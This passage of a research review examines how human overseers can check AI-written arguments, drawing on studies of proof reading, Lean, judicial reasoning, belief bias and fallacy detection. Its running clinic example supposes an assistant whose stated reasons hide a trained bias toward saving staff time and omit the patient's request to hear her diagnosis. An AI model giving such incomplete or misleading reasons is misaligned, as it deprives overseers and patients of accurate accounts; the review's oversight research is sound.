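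Annotations may even harm learning. Somali Roy, Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tested electronic proofs in which a recorded commentary explained each step while animations drew attention to the relevant lines. Students who used them did about as well on an immediate test as students who read an ordinary page, but remembered less later. In a second experiment, they tracked students' eye movements and found signs that those with the electronic version put in less effort when the commentary wasn't playing. Readers have less reason to work out how the steps connect when a commentary explains it for them.

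A familiar format can also lead people to trust a bad argument. American schools traditionally teach geometry proofs in two columns, with statements on the left and reasons on the right, much like a proof sketch. Weber describes a 1989 study by Gary Martin and Guershon Harel in which trainee primary-school teachers often judged arguments by their form, accepting flawed arguments in two columns and rejecting valid proofs in paragraphs.

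### Teaching the reader instead

Inglis and Alcock suggested training students to look for the unstated reasons between lines, as the mathematicians seemed to do. The technique, known as self-explanation, came from earlier research on science textbooks. After each line, readers explain to themselves how it follows from earlier lines or from what they already know. Rephrasing the line doesn't count. Someone self-explaining the circular argument would have to explain where n = 3m came from.

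In 2014 Hodds, Alcock and Inglis reported three experiments with a short booklet that taught university students to explain a proof to themselves as they read it. Students who read the booklet gave better explanations and scored higher on a test of proof comprehension. Their eye movements suggested that they were also concentrating harder. The booklet also worked in an ordinary lecture, and students still showed a benefit weeks later.

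This training is much more practical than 120 hours of argument mapping, and it works with any text, so an overseer wouldn't depend on the AI system to provide a special format. But Hodds and colleagues tested comprehension rather than the ability to find flaws. The closest evidence on that comes from the Seldens' interviews. The questions in those interviews seemed to help, but there were only eight students and no comparison group.

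With the clinic's argument, self-explanation should at least slow the reader down at "Doctors should not harm their patients". To explain how that leads to silence, the reader has to assume that doctors should never cause any harm at all, which is easier to doubt once stated. Self-explanation is less likely to bring the patient's request to mind, because no line of the argument depends on it.

### What a proof assistant checks

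A proof assistant is a program that checks formal proofs. Lean is one of the best known. Users state and prove theorems in Lean's own language, and Lean then verifies the proofs (ZIB, 2024). Users can build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

Lean won't accept the circular argument as a proof of the theorem, because nothing justifies n = 3m. But it can only check a proof of the statement it receives. Here are two statements in its language:

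```
theorem intended (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ n^2) : 3 ∣ n
theorem converse (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ n)   : 3 ∣ n^2
```

The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, h labels the assumption, the vertical bar means "divides", and the claim comes after the last colon. With minor edits, the circular argument is a valid proof of the second statement. Lean would accept it, so someone who wanted a proof of the first statement would have to notice that the assumption and the claim had been swapped.

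Definitions can mislead in the same way. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A statement that uses subtraction may therefore not mean what a mathematician would expect. Users can also add their own axioms, or leave a gap in a proof with the command "sorry", which lets the file compile with a warning. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* is a guide to checking whether code proves what someone says it does, and one of its questions is whether Lean is checking the proof at all.

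Reading a formal statement is easier than reading a whole formal proof, but it still takes skill. In *Unpacking the Logic of Statements* (1995), the Seldens asked 61 students to translate informally worded mathematical statements into logic. The students succeeded in 8.5% of attempts with simplified statements from calculus, and in 5% with statements from real textbooks. Spotting a bad translation is probably easier than writing a good one, but people who can't translate a statement will struggle to confirm that a model has translated it correctly.

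These limits matter more now that models produce proofs faster than people can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within 24 hours because of a sign error. OpenAI also corrected 14 manuscripts in that time, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026).

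Some of the results came without code that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors, the journalist Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

It isn't clear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. If they didn't, they support using Lean, which would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign. If they did, the mistake must have been in something Lean doesn't check, such as whether the formal statement is right or whether the code matches the written paper. Either way, three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors there were, because nobody could have read 722 manuscripts that quickly.

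Human checking is much slower. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes paid experts who met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs in two days, although reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. They passed proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, and some answers were borderline even by that standard. Models can grade proofs faster, but *QEDBench* (2026) found that their grading of university-level proofs differed systematically from that of human experts. Lean avoids both problems by checking the steps of a proof, but people still have to check the statement and the definitions.

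### Formulas as decoration

People may be impressed by mathematics they can't follow. Inglis and Alcock cite a study in which school students expected algebraic arguments to get the best marks from their teachers, even when the algebra was nonsense. But the students were guessing what their teachers would like, which may not be what they themselves found convincing.

In a 2012 experiment on what he called the "nonsense math effect", Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two pieces of research, one in anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. He took a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper and added it to one of the two abstracts, where the equation made no sense. People tended to give higher ratings to the abstract with the equation.

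Eriksson didn't find the effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine. This is mildly reassuring about doctors, but less so about a hospital's managers or a patient's family. The experiment used only two abstracts, and participants rated the quality of the research rather than looking for errors. The equation also added nothing to the abstract, whereas the symbols in a formal derivation are part of the argument, though this difference doesn't help readers who can't recognise it.

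### From theorems to duties

Some of the ways mathematicians check proofs would work just as well in ethics. An overseer can look for an unstated reason linking two lines of an argument, or test a general claim against examples, such as testing the rule that doctors should never do harm against the case of surgery.

The first difficulty is with definitions. Selden and Selden point out that a mathematical definition can't be wrong, because it creates the concept it defines. A definition of "democracy" can be wrong, because it describes something that already exists, and the same is true of "harm". A model could define harm as any kind of distress and derive a great deal from that, but nobody else would have to accept the definition.

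When two mathematicians disagree about a step, Selden and Selden say, they usually settle the matter by writing the step out in more detail until they both accept it or both see the mistake. If two doctors did this with the clinic's argument, they might reach a principle about harm that only one of them accepts. They would understand their disagreement better, but more detail wouldn't resolve it.

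Proof assistants also save less work in ethics than in mathematics. A theorem may take one line to state and a hundred pages to prove, so a reader who can trust the proof has very little left to check. The clinic's formal derivation has only seven lines. A proof assistant can verify the four that follow from the others, but those four were never in doubt, and the reader still has to check three premises and the meanings of three symbols. Computer-checked moral arguments written by language models have the same limitation.

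Checking proofs also gives people little practice at noticing something like the patient's request. A proof can leave out a necessary step, and a careful reader will notice the gap. But if a proof is valid and its premises are true, no further fact can make its conclusion false, so mathematicians have no reason to look for one.

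## What legal research shows about formal reasons

Judges, unlike mathematicians, have to look for further facts. Someone who kills on purpose is normally guilty of murder, but not if they acted in self-defence, so a judge with a valid argument for conviction still has to ask what facts it leaves out. Judging is one of the human practices closest to structured moral argument, because judges also apply vague standards such as "excessive", weigh considerations against each other and write down their reasons for others to check.

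Law also raises the question of whether people reached their conclusions for the reasons they give. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a proof is just as good if its author first believed the theorem because of a dream. A judge's reasons are supposed to be what led to the ruling, but experiments with real judges suggest that sometimes they aren't.

### What moved the judges

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real one from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an allied army, knowing that it was attacking civilians. The only question was whether "aiding and abetting" requires help directed specifically at the crime. Both sides agreed that the general had to go free if it does.

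Each judge received one of two earlier rulings by the same court, one rejecting this requirement and the other stating it. Neither ruling settled the case. The general was either a Croat who deeply regretted the bloodshed or a Serb nationalist who regretted only that "too few of Serbia's enemies died". Law professors predicted that the earlier ruling would matter more than the general's character, which has no bearing on what aiding and abetting means.

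The study's *Online Appendix* lists every decision. These are the numbers of judges who upheld the conviction:

| | Nationalist general | Regretful general | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ruling favours conviction | 7 of 7 | 4 of 11 | 11 of 18 |
| Earlier ruling favours acquittal | 6 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 9 of 14 |
| Total | 13 of 15 | 7 of 17 | 20 of 32 |

The judges upheld the nationalist's conviction 87% of the time and the regretful general's 41% of the time. The earlier ruling had no detectable effect.

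Three judges who voted to acquit gave reasons for upholding the conviction, so they probably entered the wrong verdict. Correcting their votes makes the totals 14 of 15 and 9 of 17, a gap that chance would produce about 2% of the time. The two versions also differed in more than character, since only the nationalist's prosecutors urged the court to make a strong statement that generals at headquarters can be as guilty as soldiers. That may have swayed some judges.

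In their written reasons, 20 of the 32 judges discussed the earlier ruling. None gave the general's character as a reason, though one judge mentioned his remorse in passing and still upheld the conviction.

Many of the opinions look respectable when read one at a time. One judge set aside the ruling that favoured the general as "merely dicta", meaning remarks that the court didn't need in order to decide its case. Another judge conceded that the opposite ruling was also dicta, but thought it should become law. Both positions are defensible, because the opposite ruling included a long argument on the point. Redrawing either opinion as an argument map would not show whether the general's character had influenced the judge. The experiment can show that his character influenced the judges as a group, but not whether it influenced any particular judge.

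The size of the effect is doubtful. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) report results from 299 judges in seven countries, including the Americans. Judges upheld the nationalist's conviction only nine percentage points more often, which could just about be due to chance. Without the Americans, the gap was probably five or six points. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy.

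The finding that the law has a weak effect has held up better. In the seven-country study, the precedent changed the rate of upholding by at most six percentage points. Among judges who discussed the precedent in their reasons, the difference was about 11 points, but that could also be chance. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the rulings in the accident case. All these cases were meant to be arguable, so the results don't show that judges ignore clear law.

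Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, found the reverse mismatch in Chinese judges, who were influenced by precedent even though they rarely mentioned it. They are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, so what judges write seems to depend partly on what a judgment is supposed to contain.

### Writing the reasons first

Some judges say that an opinion they had in mind "won't write", meaning that they try to justify the ruling on paper and find that they can't. If they are right, writing reasons could improve decisions even if the finished reasons are an unreliable record of how judges reached them.

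Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested this with Chinese judges. An earlier version in Liu's dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), gives the details. The 145 judges decided the case of a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. They had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence. Half of them also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with separately. The table shows the average prison sentence in years:

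| Procedure | No mention of a bribe | Bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait a minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons seems to have removed most of the bias, though the reduction was significant only at the 10% level. In a second case, about theft, the extra fact was a previous conviction, which legally should lengthen the sentence. It added about a year under all three procedures, so writing reasons didn't simply make judges ignore extra facts.

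Waiting a minute worked about as well as writing, which suggests that the benefit came from stopping to think rather than from the written form. An overseer might only need to pause before accepting a recommendation. The judges may not have known they needed to pause, since 73% of those who answered said their feelings never influenced their decisions or did so only in extreme circumstances.

The order in which judges give their reasons and verdict also matters. In another of Liu's experiments, judges decided the case of a poor man who had injured someone while taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle. The law required him to pay full compensation. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 65% ordered full payment, compared with 32% of those who gave their verdict first. The second group were also more confident, at 69% against 56%. But a finished judgment contains both parts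 either way, so a reader can't tell from its format which came first.

A third experiment changed only the wording of the lawyers' arguments. In the case, a businessman and his nephew, both kidnapped, had killed an innocent person to save themselves. Of the judges who read the arguments in plain language, 69% convicted the businessman, compared with 44% of those who read the same arguments with more legal jargon. Liu thinks the jargon made judges less emotional, which may be right. Chinese law had no settled answer to this case, so nobody can say which group judged better. But the result shows that formal wording can change a moral judgement without adding any information.

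Having to give reasons may also push people towards rules. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, by Katz and Zamir, examines this in judges. According to the summary in Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, judges who justify their decisions in writing tend to follow formal legal norms more and their sense of fairness less. That is often desirable in law, but in the clinic it could lead to worse decisions, because "doctors should not harm their patients" is easier to cite than a good reason for making an exception.

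### Reasons for a decision already made

Writing reasons helps judges less if someone else does the writing. In the last study of the 2018 article, Liu had judges delegate the writing, as many do to their clerks, and found that this reinforced their biases. Liu and Li (2024) describe a similar arrangement in a Shenzhen court, where the judge decides, a language model writes reasons for the decision, and the judge revises them. They argue that this could strengthen the judge's existing beliefs, though their experiment gave mixed results. A doctor who asks an assistant to justify a decision to stay silent runs the same risk.

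Judges can usually find a respectable legal justification for a biased decision. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, confirmed that irrelevant facts could sway Chinese judges and examined how the judges justified their decisions. The judges stretched legal concepts, adjusted their view of whether a law applied, found or denied causation, and drew different conclusions from the same facts.

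All of these techniques would work in the clinic. Someone who wanted to keep the diagnosis from the patient could count any distress as harm. They could say that her request covered ordinary results but not this one, or blame the news for distress that the illness would cause anyway. If she seemed calm, they could say she was in denial. An argument map might lead an overseer to question these claims, but some could be true, and the person making them could replace any that failed.

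### Step-by-step aids for jurors

Jurors have the opposite problem to judges. They must apply rules that they have only just heard, and some courts give them a list of questions to help. Spivak, Ogloff and Clough (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, studied these question trails with 1,007 people called for jury service in Australia. A trail puts factual questions in a logical order, with the law built into them, so that the answers lead to a verdict. A trail for the clinic might be:

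1. Has the patient asked to hear the result? If yes, go to 2. If no, go to 3.
2. Is there good evidence that she has changed her mind? If yes, go to 3. If no, tell her.
3. Would telling her now put her life at risk? If yes, get a second opinion. If no, ask her what she wants to know.

The first question would immediately expose the assistant's omission. Someone wrote this list before the assistant said anything, so unlike an argument map, it doesn't depend on what the assistant included. It also differs from the checklists in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, which GPT-4 wrote to help people check its own answers. But a trail covers only what its writers foresaw, and it contains their moral views. This one treats a patient's request as nearly decisive, and some doctors would disagree.

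Evidence for such aids is limited. Spivak (2017) noted in *Asking the right questions* that nobody had compared question trails with other improved instructions, such as plain-language directions and checklists, and set out to do so. Experiments on whether trails reduce bias have given inconsistent results. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* summarises a 2017 article by Chantelle Baguley and others, who say that the usual techniques for simplifying instructions don't always improve understanding, and that when they do, the gains are limited and overall understanding stays low.

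Courts also tend to combine several aids, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* describes a study by Kelly in which 92 psychology students watched a 55-minute trial video. One group received a transcript, and another received a pack with a chronology, a verdict flowchart and written directions on the law, so the study could not isolate the flowchart's effect. The review also describes research in which taking notes helped jurors more than having a transcript, and suggests that people may find their own documents easier to navigate. This is another reason to have overseers write something themselves.

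These studies mostly use questions with right answers to test whether jurors understand the law or remember the evidence. A juror could answer them all correctly and still miss a lawyer's bad argument. Decision trees also face the legal objection that they may interfere with a jury's right to deliberate freely. Comiskey (2016) examines this objection in *Tempest in a Teapot*, along with why American courts have been slow to adopt decision trees. An overseer needs the same freedom, because an unusual patient may not fit any of the answers a decision tree offers.

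### Diagrams of cases and evidence

Law schools have tried argument diagrams too. A test of Questmap with law students was inconclusive. Another program, LARGO, has students diagram oral arguments from the US Supreme Court. In these exchanges, a lawyer proposes a rule for deciding the case, a judge invents a case that the rule seems to get wrong, and the lawyer defends or repairs the rule. *Learning by Diagramming Supreme Court Oral Arguments* describes how LARGO analyses the student's diagram and gives feedback on how to improve it.

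The clinic's argument would suit this method. The proposed rule is that doctors should never do anything that harms a patient, and the invented case is surgery. An obvious repair is to add *without her consent*. The overseer then has to ask whether this patient consented to hearing bad news, and the answer is in the nurse's notes. So attacking a doubtful premise can lead someone to a missing fact, which rarely happens with the other formats.

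No one has yet shown that drawing such diagrams teaches law students more than working with text. *Argument Diagramming as Focusing Device* notes that law professors generally use these transcripts to teach the law, not methods of argument, so students may gain a lot from any structured practice with them.

Lawyers have also charted evidence. In the early twentieth century the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore mapped legal arguments using numbered premises, as Wikipedia's *Argument map* describes. In a Wigmore chart, each piece of evidence and each conclusion drawn from it has a number, and lines show what supports or weakens what. For example:

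1. The patient wants to know her diagnosis.
2. She told the nurse so. (Supports 1)
3. The nurse's notes record it. (Supports 2)
4. She said it before she knew that she might have cancer. (Weakens the step from 2 to 1)

A chart like this makes it easier to see where a chain of evidence could break, but not how likely it is to break. A Bayesian network adds probabilities. It is a diagram in which arrows show how the probability of one thing depends on another. Suppose 80% of patients want to know their diagnosis, and nurses record a request from half of those who do and 2% of those who don't. If the notes contain a request, the probability that the patient wants to know is

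0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.02) ≈ 99%.

If the clinic's software also pastes the same sentence into 10% of all notes at random, the probability falls to about 95%. The network can also prevent double counting. If a doctor's letter copied the nurse's note, it adds no evidence, though a reader who sees two documents may feel more certain.

In principle, these charts could help an overseer catch a false factual premise. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and precise-looking results can hide that those probabilities were guesses. A network also can't determine how much the patient's request should count against her distress.

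### The reasons behind a machine's reasons

All these aids deal with flaws that a reader could find in the argument or the evidence, but none would reveal that the stated reasons had little to do with the decision. If an AI system recommended silence because of something it didn't mention, its argument about harm could still produce a clear argument map or a valid derivation.

An overseer can judge a complete proof without knowing what led someone to write it, because if the proof is sound, its conclusion is true. But a moral argument usually depends on its author having left out nothing important, and a hidden influence can affect what the author leaves out. Suppose training had given the clinic's assistant a tendency to favour whatever saves staff time. It might write about the patient's distress, never mention time, and leave out the patient's request because it supports the opposite conclusion.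 After reading that argument, the hospital would also expect the assistant to answer differently for a calmer patient, and it might not.

The judge experiments suggest that testers could check the assistant's reasons by giving it the same notes with one irrelevant detail changed, such as whether the patient had been rude to the staff. If the recommendation changes but the reasons never mention rudeness, the reasons are incomplete. This is much easier with a model than with judges, because testers can run the same case hundreds of times. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) compiled 177,100 sets of case facts to test how fairly language models judge.

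In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, now an old model. The precedent strongly affected its rulings, but the general's character did not. In this respect GPT-4o resembled the 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared with the federal judges in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* If GPT-4o had cited the precedent as its reason, the citation would have been a better guide to its ruling than the same citation from a judge.

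But this test covered only one irrelevant influence. Testers have to think of each influence before they can vary it, and they must agree that it is irrelevant. Under the law, a general's remorse has no bearing on his guilt, but ethics has no statute that settles whether a patient's temperament should affect what her doctors tell her.

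## How moral conviction affects the detection of bad arguments

The facts that swayed judges, such as a general's remorse or a bribe, came from the case file, but readers of a moral argument usually have a bias before they start, because they already think the conclusion is right or wrong. The students who checked arithmetic had no opinion about the answers, and Ought's judges can't have cared much about film reviews they hadn't read. Results from those experiments might not hold for readers who care about the conclusion.

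### Arguments with every step written out

Psychologists often study belief bias with syllogisms, short arguments whose premises and conclusion all appear on the page. A syllogism is like a very small proof sketch, with hardly anything to remember. If people still judge it by whether they believe its conclusion, then making an argument explicit isn't enough to prevent belief bias.

In 2018, Čavojová, Šrol and Adamus studied whether people's views on abortion affect how they judge arguments. They asked 387 people in Slovakia and Poland, mostly students, for their views on abortion and then had them judge whether syllogisms were valid, according to Jarrett in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*. Some of the conclusions were pro-life, some pro-choice and some neutral. University Observer's *Feelings care about your facts* gives one example: "some of the things which should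 be supported are abortions". People tended to reject valid arguments against their own view and accept invalid arguments for it, though the effect was modest.

Students who had studied logic showed more of this bias than those who hadn't. They weren't randomly assigned to logic courses, so the courses may not have caused the difference, but they clearly didn't eliminate the bias.

Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, gave 16 political syllogisms to 924 visitors to a psychology website. In one, the premises were that all dangerous drugs should be illegal and that marijuana is a dangerous drug, and the conclusion was that marijuana should be illegal. The researchers told participants to assume the premises were true and judge only whether the conclusion followed. Participants were right 73% of the time.

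For each step to the right on a seven-point political scale, people were about 6 percentage points less likely to reject an invalid argument for a conservative conclusion, and about 2 points more likely to reject one for a liberal conclusion. As Gampa and colleagues conclude, each side was better at identifying the other side's flawed arguments, but it was also worse at recognising the other side's valid ones. Politics changed the odds of accepting an argument by about the same factor whether or not the argument was valid. This suggests that people were stricter with arguments for unwelcome conclusions but no better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

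In a second study, 1,489 people first had a short logic lesson, with four practice arguments and immediate feedback. They then judged four political arguments written in more conversational language. In one, a Judge Wilson believes that people have the right to end the life of any living thing that isn't a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, so she concludes that nobody has the right to end its life. This doesn't follow, because her rule covers only living things that aren't persons. It is the same mistake to infer that silence is permitted because it does no harm.

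People rated each argument from −3 (very confident that it was illogical) to 3 (very confident that it was logical). By the paper's estimates, validity raised an argument's rating by about two-thirds of a point. For people at either end of the political scale, an agreeable conclusion raised it by about half a point on average. In a nationally representative sample, the corresponding effects were roughly half a point and a quarter of a point. People still showed belief bias after the lesson, but everyone in the second study took it, so the study can't show whether the bias would have been worse without it.

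Other researchers have found similar effects. In a study by Aspernäs, described in PsyPost's *New research demonstrates that political ideology can taint logical reasoning* (2022), ideology interfered with logical reasoning on both the left and the right. In *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023), people's politics affected how they judged political syllogisms but not nonpolitical ones, and bonuses for correct answers didn't reduce the effect.

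By contrast, higher pay made people accept fewer wrong suggestions in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Perhaps a large enough reward gets people to do a check they know they have skipped, but doesn't help when they think an argument is obviously valid and see nothing to check.

None of these experiments presented the same arguments in ordinary prose, so structure might still reduce belief bias without removing it. *Logical ability and motivational mechanisms in argument evaluation* hints at this. Its 138 participants judged both formal and informal arguments, and favoured their own side in both, but significantly more in the informal ones. However, a syllogism is either valid or not, while the strength of an informal argument is partly a matter of opinion, which leaves more room for bias whatever the layout.

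### Everyday arguments

In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) asked students whether the reason in a one-sentence argument supported its claim. The arguments were about whether spanking is effective discipline and whether television violence causes real violence. In the flawed arguments the reason was irrelevant, as when someone argues that television violence does no harm because violent programmes contain mostly males. The study separately measured how well students could tell sound arguments from flawed ones and how readily they objected.

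In all three experiments, with 40, 118 and 173 students, people were readier to object when they disagreed with the claim. But their d′ was about the same for claims they believed and claims they didn't. To see what this means, take Wolfe and Kurby's own illustration of two readers with the same d′ of 1.09, and treat them as one doctor reading two sets of arguments:

| Conclusion | Flawed arguments she rejects | Good arguments she rejects |
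|---|---|---|
| Welcome | 60% | 20% |
| Unwelcome | 80% | 40% |

If a clinic asked a doctor who favours openness to check arguments for silence, these results suggest that she would catch more flaws than a colleague who favours silence. But she would do so only by being stricter, as any reader would if told to be.

Students with no strong opinion were no better at telling good arguments from bad than students who had one. In the third experiment, students who scored higher on LSAT questions were better at this (they had a higher d′) but were mostly just as biased. The Princeton argument-mapping seminar improved scores on LSAT-style questions, so similar training might help overseers tell good arguments from bad but still leave them too lenient toward conclusions they like.

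Wolfe and Kurby also asked students how important each issue was to them, their closest measure of moral conviction. Students who considered an issue important were significantly more likely to reject unwelcome arguments in only two of six comparisons. With only two topics and a few hundred students, the study can't settle whether strong conviction impairs people's judgment of arguments more than mild agreement does.

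The finding about d′ also has limits. Each student's d′ for one side of a topic came from just five good and five flawed arguments, so the experiments could have missed a small effect of belief. The students also weren't very good at the task. In the first experiment, their average d′ for television violence was 0.45 for one side and 0.82 for the other, which means being right about 59% and 66% of the time if they objected to half the arguments. Finally, every flaw was an irrelevant reason, and belief might affect discrimination more when the flaw is a doubtful moral premise, because a reader who accepts the premise may not see it as a flaw.

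Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, asked 152 Americans how much they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. Each person then rated the quality of one 75-word argument about each claim on a six-point scale. The good arguments gave relevant evidence. Others appealed to authority, such as Joe Biden's support for abortion rights, and the "inconsistent" ones included evidence for the opposite conclusion in the middle.

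Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher on average than appeals to authority. But ratings also rose with belief in the claim, by about 1.95 points from one end of the belief scale to the other. So the firmest believers in a claim would rate an appeal to authority about half a point higher than the firmest disbelievers would rate a good argument for the same claim.

In an earlier study by Deans-Browne and Singmann, belief had around 2.5 times the effect of argument quality. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments...*, found effects of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 for quality among 112 people. They had suspected that when readers see an argument they agree with, they remember other evidence for the same conclusion and credit it to the argument. A surprise memory test didn't consistently support this.

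These comparisons are a little unfair to readers because they compare the largest possible difference in belief with an average difference in argument quality. The measured effect of quality also depends on how flawed the researchers made the bad arguments. But those flaws weren't subtle, and subtler ones would presumably lower the ratings less.

People rated the inconsistent arguments 0.79 points lower than the good ones, although the opposing evidence could be true along with everything else in the argument. Readers may have marked these arguments down for mentioning an opposing point without answering it. If so, the clinic's assistant would get better ratings by leaving out the patient's request than by mentioning it in passing, and a developer who trained the assistant on such ratings could be teaching it to omit opposing points. This is only a possibility, because the good and inconsistent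 arguments also differed in other ways.

Some of this bias may be reasonable. *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation* gives a Bayesian justification, valid under certain conditions, for favouring arguments on one's own side. People with good reason to reject a conclusion can fairly doubt the premises, as with the argument against amputating the gangrenous leg. But having good reason to reject a conclusion doesn't justify objecting to a valid inference, and in the syllogism experiments people only had to say whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

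The border-wall map seemed to make people less harsh on unwelcome arguments. If belief mainly affects how strictly people judge arguments, a format with this effect could also make them accept flawed arguments more often.

### Emotional wording

Even readers with no opinion on a subject can react to how an argument is written. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had four language models add emotional language to 200 short fallacious arguments while trying to keep the reasoning the same. One rewritten argument, which is circular with or without the adverbs, read, "Being sadly overweight leads to a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan because it's tragically unhealthy."

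Three people judged each argument, and the researchers combined their answers. The share of arguments labelled fallacious fell from about 91% for the originals to 86% for the emotional versions. Scores for naming the right fallacy fell further, from 0.56 to about 0.48 out of 1. People found the emotional versions hardly any more convincing, so they may have become worse at identifying the flaw without being persuaded by the argument.

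The drop in detection could partly come from the rewriting. In an earlier test of eight models, about one rewrite in nine failed to preserve the original reasoning. Chen and colleagues then chose the better models and methods, but even a few altered arguments could explain some of the five-point drop. The experiment also used only fallacious originals, so it has no false-alarm rate and can't show whether the ability to tell fallacious arguments from sound ones got worse.

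Readers who reported fear or sadness were the worst at naming the fallacy, and those who reported enjoyment were the best. This is only a correlation, since the readers chose which emotion to report.

A careful argument map or proof sketch would leave out "heartbreakingly", which might help. But emotions are sometimes part of the evidence, as Chen and colleagues point out with the example of fear when a house is burning. In the clinic, the patient's likely distress is a reason against telling her. A good format would have to remove the emotional language but still list her distress as a reason.

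### Who seems to have written it

The supposed author can matter more than the wording. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 Americans 32 comments on news articles, half of them fallacious. Everyone saw comments from the same collection, all written by people with AI help, but different groups saw different labels. They rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale:

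| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The good comments averaged 3.84 and were rated similarly under every label. The gap between good and fallacious comments was therefore only about 0.5 points with a human label, compared with 1.3 with an AI label and 1.4 with no label. The label seems to have changed how well people told good comments from fallacious ones, whereas belief did not have this effect in Wolfe and Kurby's experiments.

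People who saw the two human-led labels also finished in 25 minutes on average, about three minutes sooner than people who saw the other labels, so they may have read less carefully. Both groups were equally confident.

This may reassure overseers who know that a machine wrote the argument, but advice often passes through several people. If a doctor tidies up the assistant's argument and sends it on under her own name, the next reader may treat it as human work with some AI help, and the flaws may be harder to notice than in the original.

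The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it, because people rated the unlabelled fallacies lowest of all, even though they would presumably assume that an unlabelled comment on a news site came from a human. Nahar and colleagues chose fairly neutral topics, so nobody knows whether a label would matter as much when readers already have strong views about the conclusion.

Three language models rated the same comments, and the labels had little effect on their ratings. People more often missed hasty generalisations, while the models more often missed appeals to nature and tradition. These differences support letting a model point out possible flaws, provided that people can tell good warnings from bad ones.

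### Help with spotting fallacies

*Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection* (Kutepova and Al-Khatib, 2025) tested a simple form of help with spotting fallacies. Sixty people each judged a set of ten short statements, seven of them fallacious, without assistance. Another 20 judged the same sets while talking to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, which gave hints on request but had instructions not to reveal whether an answer was right.

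Kutepova and Al-Khatib report that the F1 score rose from 0.76 to 0.90. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of objections that are correct. It can be misleading when most items are flawed, because someone who objected to all ten statements would score 0.82, better than the people who worked alone. The paper's results for each set make it possible to work out more useful figures:

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
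|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 72% | 94% |
| False-alarm rate | 46% | 37% |
| d′ | 0.7 | 1.9 |

On these figures, the people with the chatbot caught more fallacies without becoming more suspicious. It is unclear how much of this was due to the chatbot, because the researchers recruited the second group separately and accepted only people with a strong record on earlier tasks. They also asked for hints in only 22.5% of cases, so they may have reached many of their correct answers without the hints' help.

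Even with the chatbot, people rejected more than a third of the good statements. One of these was that mandatory vaccination would limit the spread of flu and protect vulnerable people. Kutepova and Al-Khatib suspect that personal beliefs about subjects like vaccination lead people to see fallacies that aren't there. Their explanation fits the experiments on belief bias, but their study didn't compare people with different views.

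Overseers may find false alarms harder to fix than missed flaws. A hint can point to a step that doesn't follow, which the reader can then check, but no single hint can show that an argument has no flaws. People also asked for more hints about the good statements than about any one type of fallacy.

### What people's ratings show

Asking people how much they like a machine's moral reasoning is not a good way to measure its quality, and *The Moral Turing Test* shows why. The method is appealing because many moral arguments have no agreed list of flaws. Participants in the study read verdicts and justifications from people and from GPT-3.5 models on 60 dilemmas, some moral and some trivial. For each response, they said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification, and the researchers averaged the two answers.

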